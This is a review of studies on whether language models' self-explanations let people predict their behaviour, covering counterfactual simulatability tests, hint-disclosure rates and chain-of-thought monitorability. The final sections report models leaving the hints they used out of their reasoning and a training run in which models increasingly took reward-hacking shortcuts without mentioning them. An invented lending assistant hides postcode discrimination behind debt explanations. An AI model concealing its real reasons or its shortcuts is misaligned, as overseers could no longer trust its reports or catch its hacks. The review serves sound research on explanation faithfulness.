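Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested self-explanations with a form of counterfactual simulation. They asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it gave the opposite one.

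To measure how often this happens, the researchers had language models write further questions related to each explanation. People then read the original question, answer and explanation, and decided which answer to each further question followed from them, if any. Two scores summarise the results:

precision = questions where the model's answer matches the prediction / questions where people could make a prediction

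generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions where people could make a prediction

In the example below, GPT-4's answer about pork belly is real and the other two are invented.

| Further question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to find bacon in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes |
| Do most restaurants in Rabat serve ham? | No | No |

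Two of the three answers match, so precision is 67%. A question about parking in Casablanca wouldn't count, because the explanation implies nothing about it. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words they contain, ignoring words such as "is" and "in". The first two questions share three of six words, a similarity of 0.5, and neither shares any with the third. The average over the three pairs is 0.17, and subtracting that from 1 gives a generality of 0.83. An explanation that applied only to bacon in Casablanca would have lower generality.

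People can make a wrong prediction even when the explanation is faithful. Suppose a model explains an answer by writing that omnivores can use chopsticks. People would expect it to say that pigs can use them, because pigs are omnivores. If the model has wrongly learned that pigs aren't omnivores, it could say that they can't without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure, which makes sense for a test of understanding, since the person's prediction was wrong.

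### What the 2023 tests found

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. In the first, the models answered questions from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the second, they chose the better of two replies to an online post. People predicted the models' answers in the first task, and GPT-4 predicted their choices in the second.

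| Precision | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, reasons after | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, reasons after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, but writing the reasoning before the answer made no clear difference to precision. To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can at least be used to detect explanations that support a different answer from the model's own.

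These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The study also didn't measure how well people could have predicted the same answers without the explanations, so a precision of 80% on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that the explanations helped. Someone who knew only GPT-4's answer, that a BLT was hard to find in Casablanca, might have made the same guess about bacon.

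The researchers also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Among the four explanations of each question, plausibility had a correlation of only about 0.01 to 0.02 with precision. Chen and colleagues concluded that noisy ratings couldn't account for such a weak correlation, because different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of almost 0.4. They warned that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more precise.

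The evidence that more plausible explanations aren't more precise is somewhat weaker than it looks. The researchers generated ten further questions for each StrategyQA explanation, and people could make predictions for about six of them on average, so one lucky or unlucky answer changes an explanation's precision by about 17 percentage points. That noise would push the correlation between plausibility and precision towards zero even if more plausible explanations were somewhat more precise. But the result gives no reason to replace a prediction test with plausibility ratings.

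### Predicting longer answers

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could predict the content of longer answers, such as summaries or medical advice, since nobody can predict their exact wording. They had GPT-4 Turbo break each explanation into small pieces of information called atomic units. For a news summary, these might be the main person's key decision, the reasons it succeeded and statistics about the results.

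The researchers then generated new articles. An article counted only if it contained something corresponding to every unit, because otherwise the explanation wouldn't fully apply. The score was

precision = units that appear in the model's new summary / all units in the explanation

If the new summary included the decision and the reasons but no statistics, precision would be 2/3.

Medical advice needed an extra step, because the explanation linked a patient's details to different recommendations. For instance, a blocked nose in the question might lead to advice to see a specialist. The researchers looked for the details in the new question and for the recommendations in the new answer.

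Human annotators checked 26 of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations for news summaries and 30 for medical advice:

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Reasoning first | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Reasons after | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Reasoning first | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Reasons after | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Precision was also higher for summaries (0.66 to 0.93) than for medical advice (0.46 to 0.66) in a larger automatic test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3. Writing the reasoning first worked better for summaries with all three models, while giving reasons afterwards worked better for medical advice. In the human check, giving reasons afterwards worked better on both tasks, so it is unclear which order is best for summaries.

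Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than answers that depend on stored knowledge. That may be true, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The instructions for summaries told the model to describe only abstract themes and warned of a heavy penalty for specific details. An explanation such as "include the key event" would correctly predict part of almost any competent summary, whether by a model or a person, so it could score well without giving people any information about this particular model. Again, the study had no comparison without explanations.

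The medical scores may also be low for reasons other than bad explanations. GPT-4 Turbo broke down only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for summaries. A small change to a patient's question can also justify different advice. The researchers give the example of someone with chest pain during exercise, whom the model might advise to warm up for longer. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The earlier explanation could be accurate for the first question but a poor guide to the model's answer to the second.

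### Prediction with and without the explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. They collected answers to StrategyQA questions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, along with both reasoning written before the answer and reasons given after it. Judges saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed question, once without the explanation and once with it.

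The researchers changed the questions in seven ways. Three sets came from asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 to write a follow-up question. The other four sets made more specific changes:

- Reversing an assumption. "Can you substitute the pins in a bowling alley lane with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars?" became a question about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.
- Adding facts. A question about whether an animal is a good pet might now mention that it is a large wild tiger.
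- Replacing a key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
- Changing a word for quantity or degree, such as "all birds" to "some birds".

Two language models served as judges. For the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, explanations raised accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points when they came before the answer and 31.5 when they came after. For the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Neither kind of explanation had a clear advantage.

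These gains look large, but most of them came from the judges answering more often. A judge could reply that it couldn't guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong prediction. Accuracy was therefore

accuracy = share of questions answered × share of those answers that were right

With GPT-4's reasoning and the questions GPT-4 wrote, the weaker judge's results were:

| | Questions answered | Right when it answered | Accuracy |
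|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% |
| With explanation | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% |

Accuracy rose by 33 points, but about 29 of those came from the judge answering more often. If it had answered 91.4% of the questions but been no more reliable when it did, accuracy would still have risen to 77%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it couldn't guess, its accuracy would have been about 69% without the explanation and 85% with it, a gain of 16 points. The explanations did help the judge make more predictions, and these were mostly right, but the 33-point gain isn't comparable with a gain for people who have to choose yes or no.

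Some of the published numbers also can't be right, because a few rows list more correct predictions than the judge made in total. These errors affect several results for replaced terms, one of the sets where the weaker judge gained most, so small differences between sets deserve little weight.

### What happened with people

Twenty-eight student volunteers made predictions about 50 of the original questions, each with seven changed versions. They saw only GPT-4's explanations and had to choose yes or no even when they were unsure.

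Participants' accuracy at predicting the model rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their evidence is weak. With about 700 predictions in each round, a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, everyone did the round without explanations first, so practice could also account for the gain. The larger rise in confidence is a concern because people who feel much surer but predict hardly any better may stop checking the model's answers.

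The table shows the results for each kind of change. The last column is the gain for the stronger language-model judge with GPT-4's reasoning, counting "cannot guess" as wrong.

| Change to the question | People without explanation | People with explanation | People's gain | Stronger judge's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | +20.5 |
| Follow-up by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 | +14.9 |
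| Follow-up by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | +18.0 |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | +4 | +18.6 |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 | +1.0 |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | +4 | +15.1 |
| Quantity or degree changed | 82% | 84% | +2 | +23.4 |

Each human percentage is based on 100 questions, so even the largest gain is only six more correct predictions. Adding facts helped people most and the stronger judge least. The language-model judges agreed with people on only about 60% of the items both had judged, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

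### Why the choice of questions changes the verdict

How much GPT-4's reasoning helped the stronger judge depended on how the questions were changed, so testing only one kind of change would have been misleading. The reasoning barely helped when facts were added, but it produced a gain of more than 23 points when words for quantity were changed. Before seeing any reasoning, the judge already answered 96% of the questions with added facts and got 82% of all those questions right, so it had little left to gain.

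How often the model changes its answer also matters. Over the full set of questions, the models changed their answer in about 35% of cases when the question had added facts, and in about half of cases when a language model had written the follow-up. Someone who always predicted the same answer as before would therefore be right about 65% of the time on the first kind of question and 50% on the second, without understanding the model. People's scores without explanations followed roughly this pattern.

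On questions with a reversed assumption, people were right only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. They probably expected the reversal to change the model's answer more often than it did, or in different cases. GPT-4's explanation for the bowling question was that Oscars have a different shape and purpose from pins. A reader can't tell from this whether GPT-4's answer would change if Oscars were shaped like pins, or stay the same because they are awards.

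An explanation helps most when it states a rule that the new question depends on. One participant read that US programmes provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer when asked whether students are guaranteed lunch. But an explanation can distract people with a detail that seems relevant. Another participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted the model's answer to a question about police officers.

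The follow-ups that language models wrote may have been a poor test of this. Hong and Roth asked for questions whose answers could be guessed from the model's first answer, and their instructions didn't include the explanation. Those questions test whether an explanation helps with cases it may not address. Chen and colleagues had generated questions from the explanation, which tests whether a rule stated in it holds. Users will face both kinds of question, so a score from either set alone doesn't measure how useful explanations are in general.

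Hong and Roth also found that explanations made the judges less likely to repeat the model's first answer. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, the tendency to repeat it fell by 20 to 30 points on follow-up questions written by language models. They describe this as a correction, but the judges' task was to predict the model, and a model that was wrong once may be wrong again, so a judge that expects it to get the next question right isn't necessarily predicting it better.

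### Useful reasons that leave out the cause

A self-explanation can improve predictions even if it leaves out what drove the answer. Suppose a lending assistant refuses everyone from the listed postcodes and approves everyone else, but always explains its decisions by the applicant's debt. In this invented group of 100 applicants, most people in listed postcodes also have high debts:

| Postcode | Debt | Applicants | Prediction from the explanation | Actual decision |
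|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | High | 40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Not listed | Low | 40 | Approve | Approve |
| Listed | Low | 10 | Approve | Refuse |
| Not listed | High | 10 | Refuse | Approve |

A person who believes the explanation would predict 80 of the 100 decisions correctly, compared with 50 by guessing, a gain of 30 points even though the explanation is false. The explanation could be good enough for a manager estimating how many loans the assistant will approve. But it would be useless to an applicant who pays off a debt to get a loan, and it would hide possible discrimination from a regulator.

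A test can reveal the omission only if it varies one cause without the other. If researchers took applicants from the first row and changed only their postcodes, the assistant would approve them all, and every prediction based on debt would be wrong. A test that included only applicants from the first two rows would give the explanation a perfect score.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found such omissions in real models. They showed models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Instead, they gave reasons based on the question's content.

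### Do models disclose the hints they use?

Researchers have turned this idea into a test of disclosure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert chose option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions it:

disclosure rate = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

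Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When a model didn't mention the hint, its explanation gave readers no reason to expect a different answer without it.

Both models date from early 2025, and these rates may not apply to newer ones. Even when the rate is low, the rest of the reasoning can still be useful. A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out in writing, but it may need to write down the steps of a long calculation to get it right. Its reasoning could then be a good guide to how it did the calculation, even if it doesn't reveal the hint's influence.

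OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make newer models' reasoning less revealing. The first is solving problems without writing out the steps, which means a reader can't inspect them. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which could let a model leave something out. Base models that were better at predicting text and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on model-generated text could increase the second.

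OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. It calls the two abilities imperfect proxies, and neither measures how often models disclose hints, since a model that can hide a hint may still mention it. Still, the results mean nobody should assume that disclosure will improve just because models become more capable.

### Training explanations to please readers

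Training can also make written reasoning less revealing. Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng's forum posts, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). It looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that get a high score without doing the task properly. The run was small and "not part of any production model", so it wasn't Gemini 4 Argon's own training.

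During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning (presumably the scoring system's access), the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

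Training a model to write explanations that readers like could have a similar effect. If readers give low ratings to an explanation that admits to using a hint, guessing or relying on a postcode, the model can get higher ratings by leaving out the admission while still doing the same thing. Google's run did not test training on readers' ratings, so it is only indirect evidence that this could happen. But both kinds of training act on what the model writes about its own behaviour, and the near-zero correlation between plausibility and precision suggests that readers' approval would do little to prevent such omissions.

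Chen and colleagues propose rewarding explanations for how well they let a simulated user predict the model, which is closer to what people need. The model could earn the reward by giving better reasons or by behaving more consistently with the reasons it gives, and either would make it easier to predict. But it could also earn the reward with safe generalities, such as "include the key event", or with the false explanation about debt, if debt and postcode went together in most test cases. To prevent this, some test cases would have to change only the suspected hidden cause, and the reward would have to depend on how much the explanation improves predictions over seeing the answer alone.
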